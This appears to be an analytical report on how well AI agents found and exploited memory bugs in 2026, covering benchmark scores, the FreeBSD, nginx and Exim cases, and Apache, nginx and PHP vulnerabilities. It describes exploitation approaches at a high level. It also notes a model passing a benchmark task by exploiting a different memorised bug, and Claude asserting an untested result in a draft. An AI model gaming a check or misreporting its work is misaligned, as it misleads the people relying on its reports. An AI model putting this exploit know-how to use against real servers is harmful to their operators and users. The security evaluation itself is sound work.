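Astra's perfect score in ExploitBench is less informative than it looks. OpenAI warns that the model may have learned about these older bugs in training. In one task, Astra could not exploit the bug it was given, so it recalled another known V8 bug and used that to run code. ExploitGym's judge would reject such a result, but ExploitBench's test for code execution only checks that the code ran. OpenAI's percentages also include credit for partial progress, so they can't be compared directly with the number of bugs on which Mythos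 Preview ran code.

To reduce the chance that Astra would rely on memorised exploits, OpenAI built its own version of the test from 20 serious V8 bugs that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra achieved code execution 39% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, though OpenAI says it reached 11.5% under looser limits. Some of the 20 bugs may be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions. Astra also found two previously unknown vulnerabilities and used them in its exploits.

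Memorisation cannot explain the whole drop from 100% to 39%, because the newer test also gives no credit for partial progress and includes official Chrome releases as targets. But Astra could not have learned about the newer test's bugs in advance, so the 39% is better evidence of its ability to exploit a newly disclosed bug, as an n-day attacker would.

OpenAI's staff also set Astra, which could direct up to 64 helper agents, to work on a widely used browser and an operating system, without giving it ideas or steering its research. After 29 hours it had found several unknown bugs in the browser and combined them into an exploit that escaped the sandbox. The staff then discovered that this build lacked some of the usual defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to make the exploit work on the official release. On the operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to write an exploit that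 let a local user gain higher privileges. OpenAI has not named either product, which protects their users but prevents outsiders from checking the claim.

An outside evaluation found weaker results on well-defended software. The security firm Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the seven in the top category, Elite. According to OpenAI's system card, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own staff had reported successes against a hardened browser and operating system. The two evaluations may have defined "hardened" differently or allowed different amounts of time.

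### How closely the tests resemble a web server

Wang and colleagues name OpenSSL and the video software FFmpeg as examples of their userspace targets but do not list all 161 projects, so it is unclear whether ExploitGym includes Apache or nginx. OpenSSL is relevant, though, because many Apache servers depend on it.

Even if ExploitGym includes Apache, the agents may not have attacked it as a running server. Lee and Brumley describe the benchmark's userspace targets as fuzzing harnesses, small programs that pass an input directly to one part of a larger project. A harness for a web server might call only the function that reads request headers. An input that triggers a bug through the harness might never reach the faulty code on the full server.

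A test harness also normally has no other users changing its heap, so an agent can learn the layout through repeated attempts. This matters most for heap overflows and use-after-free bugs, and much less for stack overflows.

In this respect, the Linux kernel is a better stand-in for a busy server than the userspace programs, because kernel exploits face many of the same obstacles. Wang and colleagues list these as a heap that other processes disturb, timing that the attacker cannot fully control, differences between builds, and little information after a crash. With defences on, Mythos Preview exploited three of the 193 kernel bugs (about 2%) and GPT-5.5 exploited eight (about 4%).

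But someone attacking the kernel, unlike a website visitor, can already run programs on the machine, so even the kernel results may overstate how often agents would succeed in remote attacks.

Leaked addresses are easier to use in V8 than in Apache, but a V8 exploit must also escape a sandbox that Apache does not have. An agent that can't escape that sandbox might still be able to exploit an Apache bug that reveals enough about memory.

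The benchmark scores also don't separately measure the effect of Apache's workers sharing a memory layout and canary. An agent that fails against a test program whose addresses change after each crash might still succeed against a forking server, where the addresses stay the same.

Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test, includes software closer to a web server. It has 22 targets modelled on components of OpenAI's systems: five runtimes (programs that run other programs' code), 14 file-format parsers, and three egress proxies (programs that control a network's outgoing requests). The agent receives the source code and has to find a bug as well as exploit it. The software's developers knew about only one of the bugs.

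Astra succeeded on ten of the 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. Astra exploited four of the runtimes, five of the parsers and one of the three proxies. A proxy handles network requests much as Apache does, and Apache can serve as one, so the proxy exploit is the closest result in these tests to an attack on a web server. Three proxies are too few to estimate a success rate. OpenAI is withholding the names of the affected software until its developers have fixed the bugs, so outsiders cannot yet judge whether the proxy was as well tested as Apache or whether its bug was a memory-safety bug.

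## How much of the work people did in the published exploits

Readers can judge how much people contributed to a published exploit only from what the researchers recorded, whereas a benchmark fixes in advance how much help an agent receives. Three cases from the spring of 2026 are documented unusually fully, all involving network software written in C: the file-sharing server in the FreeBSD operating system, the nginx web server and the Exim mail server. In each case a model wrote most or all of the exploit code, while people decided what would count as success and which conditions were realistic.

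### FreeBSD: one bug, with and without a supervisor

The FreeBSD bug is a stack overflow in the kernel code that checks requests to the file-sharing server. FreeBSD (2026) announced it on 26 March, listed all supported versions as affected and credited "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". The kernel runs with full privileges, so an attacker who exploits the bug controls the whole machine, not just one low-privilege worker as on Apache.

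Calif began its session with Claude three days later, working from the public advisory. According to Calif's *Claude Wrote a Full FreeBSD Remote Kernel RCE with Root Shell* (2026), the session ran from 9:45 a.m. to 5 p.m. and included the four hours of work, and the person supervising Claude was away from the keyboard for much of the session.

Calif published all 44 of the supervisor's prompts, and few of them contain technical advice. In one, the supervisor pointed out that FreeBSD's fixed kernel addresses should make the job easy. In another, the supervisor told Claude to trigger the bug first, then gain control of the processor, then build the rest. When Claude needed a tool, the supervisor told it to install whatever it wanted. The most substantial help was telling Claude to read an earlier remote exploit in a neighbouring folder as a model for the last stage. The supervisor later asked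 for an explanation that would suit someone who had never seen that exploit, so Claude had probably borrowed from it.

The supervisor spent more effort keeping Claude to the goal. Claude proposed solutions that required prior access to the server, a file already planted on it, or a change to its default settings. The supervisor rejected each one because a remote attacker would have none of these advantages. Seven of the prompts dealt only with the write-up or the log, and several others only told Claude to continue.

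Calif lists six problems that Claude solved. Among other things, Claude built a virtual FreeBSD machine on which the bug was reachable over a network, and it kept the server running during the attack. It used crash records to correct its first estimates of the memory layout, and it traced a recurring crash to settings that a debugger had left behind. Much of this is the slow diagnostic work needed to turn a crash into a working exploit.

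According to Calif, Claude wrote two exploits and both worked on the first try. That can only be true of the finished versions, because the prompts show that Claude got stuck more than once. Calif also mentions an exploit, shared with it privately, that used a different strategy and took six rounds of messages. Carlini and colleagues give the same number for Mythos Preview's exploit, so this may be the same one. If it is, the prompts document only one exploit by the older Opus 4.6.

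Anthropic's claim for Mythos Preview is much stronger. Carlini and colleagues write that no human took part in finding or exploiting the bug after the initial request. They used their usual scaffold, the software that starts a model and gives it tools and instructions. They added only a request to write exploits, so that Anthropic could report the most serious bugs first. After several hours and hundreds of files, the model delivered a working exploit.

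Carlini mentions a separate scaffold for exploitation in emails to flyingpenguin, so a person did step in between the two stages, but only to start the second. Carlini and colleagues also paraphrase their prompts instead of printing them, so outsiders can check Calif's account of the human role more closely than Anthropic's.

The two exploits may also require different things from an attacker. According to the official description of the flaw, reproduced in OpenCVE's *Remote code execution via RPCSEC_GSS packet validation*, a stranger can cause the overflow, but the attacker who runs code in the kernel is a logged-in user. Calif's test network included a login server, and the supervisor twice asked Claude why the exploit needed it. But Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview found a way to reach the faulty code without an account, which would let anyone on the internet take over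 the machine.

If that is right, Mythos Preview solved a problem that Opus 4.6 had avoided. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic. Its disclosure record for the bug, *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*, lists a severity of "high" from both Claude and FreeBSD's maintainers, but no rating from an outside security firm.

The critics objected that the target was weak because it had fixed kernel addresses and no canary on the affected function. This objection applies equally to both exploits. The canary was missing because FreeBSD's compiler settings added one only to functions with text buffers, and this buffer held integers. One reader commented under Calif's article that AI had now reached the level of 1990s exploit writing, which is reasonable as a judgement of difficulty.

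But the gap in FreeBSD's defences was not obvious from the source code. Carlini and colleagues write that they might have expected canaries to make the bug unexploitable, and only an attempt at an exploit revealed that this function had none. Large C programs can contain other functions that a defence misses, and an agent cheap enough to try exploiting every bug will find some of them.

In Calif's session, Claude exploited a known bug, starting from an advisory that named the fault, and Calif's supervisor corrected its course many times. In the runs behind Anthropic's claim, Mythos Preview had no advisory to read. Carlini set up and started those runs, but there is no sign in either account that he helped with the exploit itself.

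### nginx: from a correct report to a realistic attack

The nginx bug is a heap overflow in an optional module that lets clients manage files on the server. It affects only servers that include the module and use a certain combination of settings. Calif thinks that few servers are exposed but that the consequences for them are severe, because an attacker can read or write files outside the folder opened to clients. Calif reported the bug on 10 March 2026, and nginx 1.29.7 fixed it on 24 March.

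Claude correctly identified the type of bug and the faulty code in its original report, which included an input that crashed a worker. The exploit then went through three versions as Calif's three researchers compared results.

The first version let an attacker write files with contents of their choice, which can lead to code execution on a server that also runs scripts. It worked only on a server with a very unusual arrangement of folders. The second version read existing files instead and needed fewer conditions. The third could write files again, and instead of the unusual folders it needed one setting that some administrators use for unrelated reasons. All three gave access to files without taking control of the processor, so address randomisation and stack canaries probably did little to hinder them.

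The researchers also checked Claude's claims. One of them doubted a statement in a draft of the write-up that the second version never crashed a worker, which Claude had not tested. When they had Claude try all 16 possible memory alignments, two crashed the worker before the exploit had touched any file. If each alignment were equally likely, an attacker would fail one time in eight. The researchers also found that Claude had miscounted how much text the attacker could control.

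Calif describes the division of labour as "we picked which constraint to attack, it did the byte-level work". It adds that Claude could test the decisive ideas faster than the researchers could, but did not come up with them. Calif's account of the third version gives Claude a little more credit. The researchers asked whether there was another way to meet an awkward condition and suggested one, which nginx blocked. Claude then tried several alternatives and found the setting under which one of them worked.

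The researchers mainly supplied knowledge of how people run web servers. Calif's FreeBSD supervisor had done the same by rejecting shortcuts that a remote attacker could not take. Nobody in the nginx case put that knowledge in Claude's instructions at the start, so Calif's account cannot show whether Claude needed the researchers' judgement during the work or only needed the information earlier.

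An AI tool that monitors changes to public source code also reproduced part of this work without any of the three researchers. On the day the fix came out, the tool produced a crash from it, before any advisory had named the affected module. This gave an n-day attacker a triggering input on the first day. But the tool produced only a crash, which Claude already had before the three researchers began, so Calif overstates the case when it concludes that the time between the fix and a reproducible exploit had fallen to zero days.

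### Exim: progress until the full defences came on

Exim resembles Apache more closely than the FreeBSD kernel does. It is a C server that runs as an ordinary program and manages much of its memory in pools, and most Linux users install it as a package with the standard defences turned on. The security company XBOW found a use-after-free in Exim's handling of encrypted connections that makes the server write one character into memory it has already released. The bug affects versions built with the GnuTLS encryption library, the default on Debian and Ubuntu, and needs almost no special configuration. Exim's maintainers released a fix on 12 May 2026.

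*Dead.Letter (CVE-2026-45185) How XBOW found an unauthenticated RCE on Exim* (Kirschbaum and Luksenberg, 2026) describes a contest that XBOW held in the days between reporting the bug and its publication. One part of the team set XBOW Native, an AI system then in early testing, to write an exploit by itself. One of the two authors, who had written exploits professionally for almost ten years but had never read Exim's source code before, worked on the same bug with a language model as his assistant.

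The contest was meant to test a fully autonomous system, but XBOW's staff divided the task into stages, much as they would for a junior colleague.

| Target | XBOW Native | Researcher with a model |
|---|---|---|
| No address randomisation, main program at a fixed address | Code execution | Not attempted |
| Address randomisation on, main program still at a fixed address | Code execution | Not attempted |
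| Production build with its normal defences | Nothing | One leaked stack address |

The researcher thought XBOW Native's first exploit was a set of standard techniques from hacking competitions. He found the second more impressive because it was closely adapted to Exim, though he noted that several published Exim exploits had taken a similar approach and that the model had probably learned from them. He also did not know whether his colleagues had given the system internet access or hints in its prompt. The stages they chose certainly helped, because the system could solve an easier version of the problem before they added the next difficulty.

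On the production build, where the main program's location in memory was also unpredictable, XBOW Native kept trying for a while but did not obtain a single usable address. The two earlier exploits therefore show that even such a small write can lead to code execution, but they do not show that this is possible on Exim as Debian or Ubuntu ships it.

The researcher's own work is harder to separate from the model's. He worked out how he wanted Exim's memory arranged, and had the model write a script that collected his methods for arranging it. When he asked for a bug that would use up memory without side effects, the model found one in under ten minutes, after a few wrong suggestions. Later he gave the model the script and a drawing of the layout, and it produced that layout within minutes.

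He then asked the model to leak an address without suggesting a method, and it used one he had not considered. He counts this as a victory for the human side, and it did depend on his preparation, but the model found the leak itself. He is withholding the method in case it can still be used, so outsiders cannot check how it works.

The researcher caused the worst setback by not specifying a version of Exim when he had the model set up the test machine. The model installed the newest release instead of Ubuntu's package, and a small difference in how that release arranged memory made his plan much harder. He spent days on the wrong target before noticing. An expert can supply the knowledge of real servers that a model lacks, but has to remember to include it in the instructions.

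The researcher did not complete an exploit in the time either, as he acknowledged. He stopped after the leak to write the article, and concluded that language models alone were not "quite ready to write exploits against real-world software yet". One trial of an unfinished product against one expert, who was also learning to work with a model, cannot establish how the two compare in general. The models are also several months old, and newer ones score much higher on benchmarks.

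### How autonomous the agents were

"Autonomous" means something different in each of these accounts. Lbath and colleagues offer a common scale, adapted from the levels of driving automation, that defines each level by the work left to a person. The last column below applies their definitions to the three cases.

| Level | What the system does | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing | None |
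| A1 | Advises a person, who performs every action | The Exim researcher's early use of a model to check his reading of the code |
| A2 | Carries out specific steps that a person sets | His later use of it to build tools he had described |
| A3 | Plans and runs the whole task, but a person prepares each target or helps when it gets stuck | Calif's FreeBSD and nginx exploits, and XBOW Native's two Exim exploits |
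| A4 | Completes the task on a given target without human intervention | Mythos Preview's FreeBSD exploit, on Anthropic's account |
| A5 | Chooses its own work across many targets over long periods and recovers from its own failures | None |

The scale from Lbath and colleagues partly resolves the dispute over Carlini's scaffold. It counts the scaffold as part of the system, so writing one in advance does not lower a run's level, and neither does checking the results afterwards. But a run in which a person prepares each target belongs at A3, and Carlini built the FreeBSD environment, so a strict reader could put his run at A3 too. In Calif's session, by contrast, Claude built its own test machine but needed a person later.

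Lbath and colleagues grade correctness separately, as the share of a system's delivered results that the recipient or an independent reviewer accepts:

correctness = confirmed results / delivered results.

At C0 most results are wrong, and the autonomy level does not count. At C1 most results are right. At C2 they are right as often as an expert's, or about 90% of the time if no expert rate exists. C3 requires the same accuracy in code that experts and automatic tools have examined for years. This measure doesn't count what a system misses, so an agent that reports ten real bugs and overlooks 90 others would score 100%.

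A third grade describes the evidence. E1 means the system's developer reported the result, E2 means the report contains details others can check, and E3 means an independent party confirmed it. Calif's FreeBSD session would qualify for E2 because the firm published its prompts and the exploit. The evidence for Anthropic's case is mixed, because FreeBSD confirmed the bug but the claim that nobody helped with the exploit comes only from Anthropic.

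Lbath and colleagues conclude that by November 2026, agents had found and validated vulnerabilities in real software at A4 with expert correctness. This was true of systems at every level of access, from those inside AI companies to open-weight models. Outside firms confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 findings by Mythos Preview, which reached C3. On one production codebase, 94.5% of the reports produced with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, proved true. In 2024, most systems only carried out individual steps in processes that people had designed.

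The review also places some agents at A5. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating chose outside systems to attack, and found and exploited unknown vulnerabilities in them. Breaking into a company does not require a memory-safety bug, so this is stronger evidence of agents' independence than of their ability to exploit a C server.

These ratings involve a lot of judgement. AI agents searched and scored a collection of 53,057 sources, and two of the human authors checked the results. When the two first scored 16 categories, they agreed with the agents on the autonomy level in only ten. They clarified their rules, had everything scored again, and then agreed on the top level in 15 of the 16. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and versions of Claude did most of the scoring, even though Claude's own abilities were among the things being scored.

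### Why a validated vulnerability may not be an exploit

Lbath and colleagues use "validating a vulnerability" to mean deciding whether a suspected bug is real and, if it is, supplying a proof. The proof can be a working exploit or any other input or procedure that demonstrates the flaw, so for a memory bug it can be a crash. Claude's first report on nginx met this standard before the three researchers had done anything with it, as did the AI tool that reproduced the crash from the fix.

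A model can be excellent at validating bugs and poor at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs, all of them real, but almost never managed to exploit one. Memory bugs are particularly easy to validate because AddressSanitizer detects the illegal access automatically. No comparable tool shows whether an attacker could use that access to gain control.

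The gap is smaller for newer models but still large. In a comparison by Anthropic that Lbath and colleagues cite, Mythos Preview developed complete exploits for browser-engine bugs in 14% of attempts, while outside firms confirmed 90.6% of its findings. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the exploit rate includes every failed attempt, whereas the confirmation rate covers only the bugs an agent reports, and an agent can raise it by leaving out doubtful ones.

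Some validated bugs may never lead to an exploit. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old heap overflow in FFmpeg that automatic testing and human reviewers had missed. The crash was real, and finding it was impressive because FFmpeg is among the most heavily tested C projects. But the bug lets an attacker write only a few bytes past the end of a buffer, so Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

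## What AI has found and exploited in Apache, nginx and PHP

In 2026, AI tools found serious memory bugs in Apache, nginx and PHP. Researchers who used such tools also built working exploits for nginx and PHP, and the PHP exploits can run an attacker's code inside Apache on servers that load PHP as a module. None of the well-documented cases from that year shows an AI agent gaining code execution on an Apache server in its default configuration without human help.

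### Apache's 17 memory-corruption bugs

In 2025 the Apache Software Foundation fixed 14 security flaws in its HTTP server, none of which corrupted memory. Between May and November 2026 it fixed 47. Going by the foundation's descriptions, 17 of those can corrupt memory, and another five let the server read past the end of a buffer.

| Release | Date in 2026 | Security flaws fixed | Can corrupt memory | Read past a buffer |
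|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4.67 | 4 May | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| 2.4.68 | 8 June | 13 | 6 | 2 |
| 2.4.69 | 1 October | 20 | 7 | 0 |
| 2.4.71 | 11 November | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Two more flaws in 2.4.69 are errors in calculating sizes, which may also corrupt memory. The total is very high for Apache. Stack.watch's *HTTP Server Apache HTTP Server*, a running count of published vulnerabilities, lists no more than 18 for any year from 2018 to 2025.

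It is hard to tell how much of the rise is due to AI, because the foundation names the people who reported each bug but seldom their tools. Three entries credit an AI company or its software. Anthropic's OSS Scanner found a race condition in the HTTP/2 module, and Calif found one flaw with OpenAI's Codex and another with Anthropic. AISLE, the startup that tested open-weight models on the FreeBSD bug, found or helped to find six. Zhenpeng Lin of depthfirst, a security company, has seven reports dated 27 April, which suggests an automated search but does not prove one. AI therefore probably helped to find well over three of the 47 bugs.

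Several people often found the same flaw before the fix came out. One June entry lists ten separate finders, and one October entry lists eight. If that many researchers can find a bug independently, an attacker with similar tools probably can too.

However, few of these bugs seem to allow code execution. Apache's developers rated 11 of the 17 low severity and four moderate, and mentioned possible code execution for only three. Stack.watch lists the use-after-free in mod_ldap at 9.8 out of 10, although Apache's developers rated it low. The ratings probably differ because they give different weight to the configuration an attack needs.

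The flaw that Calif found with Codex instead lets an attacker exhaust a server's memory. It affected nginx and Microsoft's web server as well as Apache. In Calif's tests, Apache 2.4.67 filled 32 gigabytes in 18 seconds, according to Linuxiac's *New HTTP/2 Bomb DoS Attack Hits Nginx, Apache, IIS, Envoy, and Pingora*. The attack can take a site offline, but it doesn't corrupt memory, so an attacker can't build an exploit from it.

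### Overflows that need a hostile backend

Many sites use Apache as a reverse proxy, which passes each request to a backend server and returns the response to the visitor. Apache therefore has to parse whatever the backend sends. A missing length check in the parsing code can go unnoticed for years because backends normally send well-formed data.

Several of the memory-corruption bugs that Apache fixed in June were of this kind. The table covers all six in release 2.4.68.

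| Affected part | Class | What an attack needs | Present since | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mod_proxy_html, which rewrites links in pages | Buffer overflow | A hostile backend | 2.4.0 | Elhanan Haenel; Junhui Lee |
| The proxy's handling of cookies | Heap overflow | A hostile backend | 2.4.0 | Arkadi Vainbrand; depthfirst |
| mod_xml2enc, which converts character encodings | Heap overflow | Untrusted content and a particular setting | 2.4.0 | Zhenpeng Lin |
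| Regular expressions (search patterns) | Write before the start of a buffer | A crafted pattern in the server's own configuration | 2.4.0 | Zhenpeng Lin; Bartlomiej Dmitruk |
| mod_ldap | Use-after-free | LDAP settings for individual directories | 2.4.0 | Pavel Kohout of AISLE |
| mod_http2 | Use-after-free | A server that has run out of file handles | 2.4.55 | Sam Lovejoy of IBM |

Five of the six date from the start of the 2.4 series in 2012, so reviewers had missed them for about 14 years. The foundation does not mention an exploit for any of them.

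An attacker must already control a backend, or get Apache to forward requests to one, to use either of the first two bugs. The bugs matter most after an earlier break-in, when someone who has taken over an application server might use them against the Apache server in front of it. But they may let that attacker do very little. In a similar case fixed in May, a hostile backend could write only four bytes past the end of a heap buffer.

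One of the October fixes, in release 2.4.69, repaired a stack overflow in mod_vhost_alias, a module that picks a site's folder from its name, but came with a new one-byte stack overflow in the same module. The original overflow affected only servers whose administrators had used certain options and raised a size limit above its default. The foundation had a report of the new one by 5 October, four days after the release, and credits five finders. Researchers were evidently reading the new code closely, and attackers looking for n-days can do the same.

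### Two HTTP/2 bugs that could lead to code execution

The two most serious Apache bugs of 2026 are both in the code that handles HTTP/2, a newer version of the web's protocol that carries many requests over one connection. Most builds of Apache include HTTP/2 support, but an administrator has to turn it on, which many do because it makes pages load faster.

The first, CVE-2026-23918, is a double free that affects only version 2.4.66, released on 4 December 2025. Bartlomiej Dmitruk, co-founder of the security company Striga.ai, and Stanislaw Strzalkowski of ISEC.pl found the bug, and their report reached the Apache Software Foundation six days after the release. Apache's developers fixed the source code the next day but did not release the corrected version, 2.4.67, until 4 May 2026. For almost five months, anyone who followed changes to the source code could study the fix while up-to-date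 servers with HTTP/2 enabled remained vulnerable.

Dmitruk calls crashing a worker with this bug "trivial" in The Hacker News' *Critical Apache HTTP/2 Flaw (CVE-2026-23918) Enables DoS and Potential RCE* (2026). The attack needs no login. Apache replaces each crashed worker, but an attacker can keep crashing them for as long as they like. The bug does not affect servers that give each connection its own process instead of using threads.

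Code execution was much harder. The two researchers built an exploit that worked in their laboratory on 64-bit Intel-type processors. It relies on a memory setting that is the default on Debian-based systems and in Apache's official container image. An attacker on the internet would also need an information leak. Even then, part of the attack depends on chance, though Dmitruk said it succeeded within minutes in the laboratory.

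This exploit therefore achieved code execution in a laboratory, the third of the four results in the first section, but not the fourth. It is also not evidence about agents, because neither the foundation nor The Hacker News mentions any use of AI, and people may have done all the work.

AI clearly did help find the second bug, CVE-2026-119618. It is a race condition that can corrupt the heap, and the foundation rated it critical because it can lead to code execution. Anthropic's OSS Scanner found it, and the foundation received the report on 26 October. Anthony Weems and Simon Scannell of Google's cloud security research team reported it independently eight days later. It affects versions 2.4.55 to 2.4.70, so it had been in Apache since January 2023. Release 2.4.71 fixed it on 11 November.

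The bug can be triggered. The only direct test for it corrupts memory and crashes Apache's processes, according to *Free Apache HTTP/2 vulnerability scanner*, a security vendor's page about its own tool. The scanner therefore checks only whether HTTP/2 is on and whether the server reports an affected version. That check can raise false alarms because Red Hat and some other distributors add the fix without changing the version number.

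Nobody is known to have turned those crashes into a public exploit. In mid-November the security company Wiz knew of no public exploit and no attacks, according to TecnoAndroid's *Apache HTTP Server*, an Italian news report. At about that time, a scanner vendor's database entry for the bug, also titled *Apache HTTP Server*, marked it as absent from the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. Either company may have built an exploit privately, though it would have had to overcome the timing problems that all race conditions pose. On the public evidence, Anthropic's scanner found a serious bug in Apache but did not exploit it.

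Wiz found vulnerable copies of Apache in 64% of the cloud environments it monitors, according to Root.cz's *Apache*, a Czech news report. The figure does not account for configuration, so it includes servers with HTTP/2 turned off, which this bug does not affect.

### nginx2root

nginx had an equally unusual year. The security company Xint counted two new nginx security advisories in 2025 and 26 in 2026 up to mid-November, according to Cybernews' *Massive vulnerabilities found in NGINX* (2026). One of the early ones was for the overflow in the file-management module that Calif exploited with Claude's help.

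On 18 November, Xint and several other firms disclosed five more, which Xint named nginx2root. F5, which develops nginx, rated each 9.2 out of 10. The table combines details from Help Net Security's *NGINX2Root* (2026) and Hacktron's *nginx2root*.

| Bug | Class | Configuration it needs | First affected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-123007 | Miscalculated length, causing reads and writes outside a heap buffer | HTTP/2 on | 1.9.5 |
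| CVE-2026-123633 | Use-after-free | HTTP/2 on, requests forwarded to a backend | 1.19.7 |
| CVE-2026-121810 | Use-after-free | HTTP/3 on; requests forwarded to a backend in Xint's attack | 1.25.0 |
| CVE-2026-123634 | Use-after-free | A particular combination of forwarding settings | 0.6.18 |
| CVE-2026-113425 | Use-after-free | nginx used as a mail proxy | 0.5.33 |

Versions 1.30.7 and 1.31.9 fix all five. Administrators have to restart nginx after the update, because reloading its configuration leaves the old program running.

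CVE-2026-123007 has the simplest requirements and had been in nginx since 2015. Six teams, at Xint, Wiz, Rapid7, Ikotas Labs, Palo Alto Networks and Metnir, independently found it or the other HTTP/2 bug in 2026. Some of them used AI models and worked with OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Critical Vulnerabilities Found in NGINX*. Specialists had examined nginx for two decades, so six teams probably wouldn't have found these bugs at about the same time without some change in their tools.

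Xint makes the strongest claim about AI. It said its platform found four of the five bugs "without human guidance", as quoted in iTnews' *Nginx servers rootable through critical flaws, unpatched Linux kernel bug*. If true, the platform autonomously found bugs in a well-tested C server. But Xint sells the platform, and its statement covers finding the bugs, not exploiting them.

People or AI tools at three firms wrote exploits. Xint says it has one for each of the five bugs. Wiz says it achieved reliable code execution, despite address randomisation, on an nginx server that only delivered static files and had no backend or third-party modules. That setup is close to a basic installation, except that HTTP/2 was on. Neither Xint nor Wiz had released its exploits by 19 November, so outsiders could not check how reliable they were. It is also unclear how much of the exploit writing at either firm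 was done by AI.

Stephen Fewer of Rapid7 published an exploit for CVE-2026-123007 on the day of the disclosure. It works only with certain builds for 64-bit Intel-type processors and has to obtain memory addresses from the server first. It also needs about 128 gigabytes of traffic over one connection. Because nginx closes that connection after an hour, an attacker would have to sustain almost 300 megabits a second for the whole hour. Many connections cannot do this, and an administrator might well notice the traffic.

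Wiz's claim of reliability and Fewer's restrictions do not necessarily conflict. Wiz had two HTTP/2 bugs to work with and may have found a better method. Fewer wrote that other methods might be possible, though he knew of none. It would therefore be a mistake to judge a bug's danger by the first published exploit.

An attacker who succeeds with any of the five gets only the limited rights of an nginx worker. Xint then combined the nginx bugs with a flaw it had found in the Linux kernel. In its tests, an attacker who controlled a worker could reliably take full control of the machine, even from inside a container, which is meant to isolate a program from the rest of the system. The kernel flaw had no fix when Xint disclosed it, but administrators can reduce the risk by blocking the network protocol it affects, which few web servers need.

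By 19 November nobody had reported an attack that used any of the five nginx bugs.

### PHP2Shell and the road to a working exploit

PHP is a separate program from Apache, but it often runs inside Apache's workers through a module called mod_php. A memory bug in PHP can then give an attacker control of an Apache worker. Many sites instead use PHP-FPM, which runs PHP in its own processes.

PHP2Shell consists of two bugs in the PHP interpreter, each rated 9.2 out of 10. In the first, CVE-2026-109618, PHP runs out of memory while handling a request, and its clean-up code then treats half-built data as complete. The second, CVE-2026-109619, is a kind of use-after-free in which PHP keeps using memory that it released after an earlier request failed. Because the bugs are in PHP itself, a site can be vulnerable even if its own code has no flaws.

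People had noted this general type of flaw decades earlier but largely forgot about it because it seemed too hard to exploit, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Mother Jones. PHP's developers had known of the specific problem since 2024. In their review of the incident, described by Tom's Hardware, they wrote that it had not seemed urgent and that they had debated how to fix it without breaking other people's extensions. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

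On 30 July 2026 Calif began to examine PHP as part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives researchers access to its models so that they can find flaws in open-source software. Ryan Austin of Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol. Calif's own timeline, reproduced in OKDIARIO's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje que mueve el 70%* (2026), a Spanish news report, has these steps:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
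|---|---|
| 1 August | Austin finds several possible routes of attack |
| 11 August | Calif reports the first bug to PHP |
| 14 August | Calif sends PHP a demonstration exploit |
| 15 August | PHP confirms that the exploit works |
| 21 August | Calif makes its second report |

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August instead. Both dates could be right if Austin found promising routes on 1 August and took ten days to confirm that one was a real vulnerability. Either way, Calif had a confirmed exploit 16 days after starting the audit.

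Calif says it used the exploits to take control of current versions of WordPress, Drupal and Joomla without logging in. It lists MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, among the other affected programs.

Two other groups found the flaws independently. Researchers at OpenAI identified the first one on 11 August, the day Calif reported it. Wiz found its first flaw on 19 August and reported it five days later. Wiz used its own tool with GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and said that one researcher had done in a week what would have taken a large team months. Wiz has an interest in making that claim, but three discoveries within three weeks suggest that the new models were the deciding factor.

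It is less clear how much the model contributed to the exploit itself, since Calif combined AI tools with human expertise, according to The Vanguard USA. Austin said he used only models and tools that others could get. An expert who decides which leads to pursue still gives the agent important help, so the work probably belongs at A3 or below on the scale that Lbath and colleagues proposed.

The memory corruption behind these flaws was always there, and a person with enough time might have found a way to use it. Tom's Hardware objected that if only AI could make the flaws exploitable, they would have been harmless without it. That was perhaps true in practice for a while.

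PHP2Shell is also the case from this year that comes closest to an AI agent exploiting Apache. PHP's developers considered mod_php the most dangerous setup, because an attack there succeeds before any of the site's own code runs. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* (2026) lists code execution on mod_php as confirmed for both bugs, and code execution through the first bug works with PHP's default limits on memory and input. Only the second bug had a complete exploit on PHP-FPM. The evidence for two less common setups, FrankenPHP and LiteSpeed, came only from reading the source code.

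The faulty code is in PHP, which Apache does not include, and an expert helped produce the best-documented exploit, so this still falls short of an unaided agent taking over a default Apache server.

### The leak, the patch and the attacks

Calif had a working exploit within about two weeks, but the fix took another two months because it required major changes to PHP's engine. PHP's developers planned to release the fix on 22 October and had to keep the details secret until then.

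Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to use the PHP flaws on 17 October, and the company could not tell how the attacker had learned of them. On 20 October the bugs' official identifiers became public, along with protective measures that PHP had shared with operators of important systems. IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* reported that a working exploit had also leaked. PHP's developers disputed this and said that the exploits in circulation did not work, according to TecnoAndroid's *PHP2Shell, CISA conferma attacchi attivi alle falle di PHP*.

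The developers released the fixes on 21 October, a day early, in PHP 8.2.35, 8.3.36, 8.4.27 and 8.5.12. Almost every version since PHP 5.4, released in 2012, has at least one of the bugs. For PHP 7.4 to 8.1, which no longer get regular updates, the developers published minimal patches that people could apply to the source code themselves. They released no fix for older versions. Two days later they warned of a related flaw that also affected the fixed versions, but only with an unusual combination of settings and application code.

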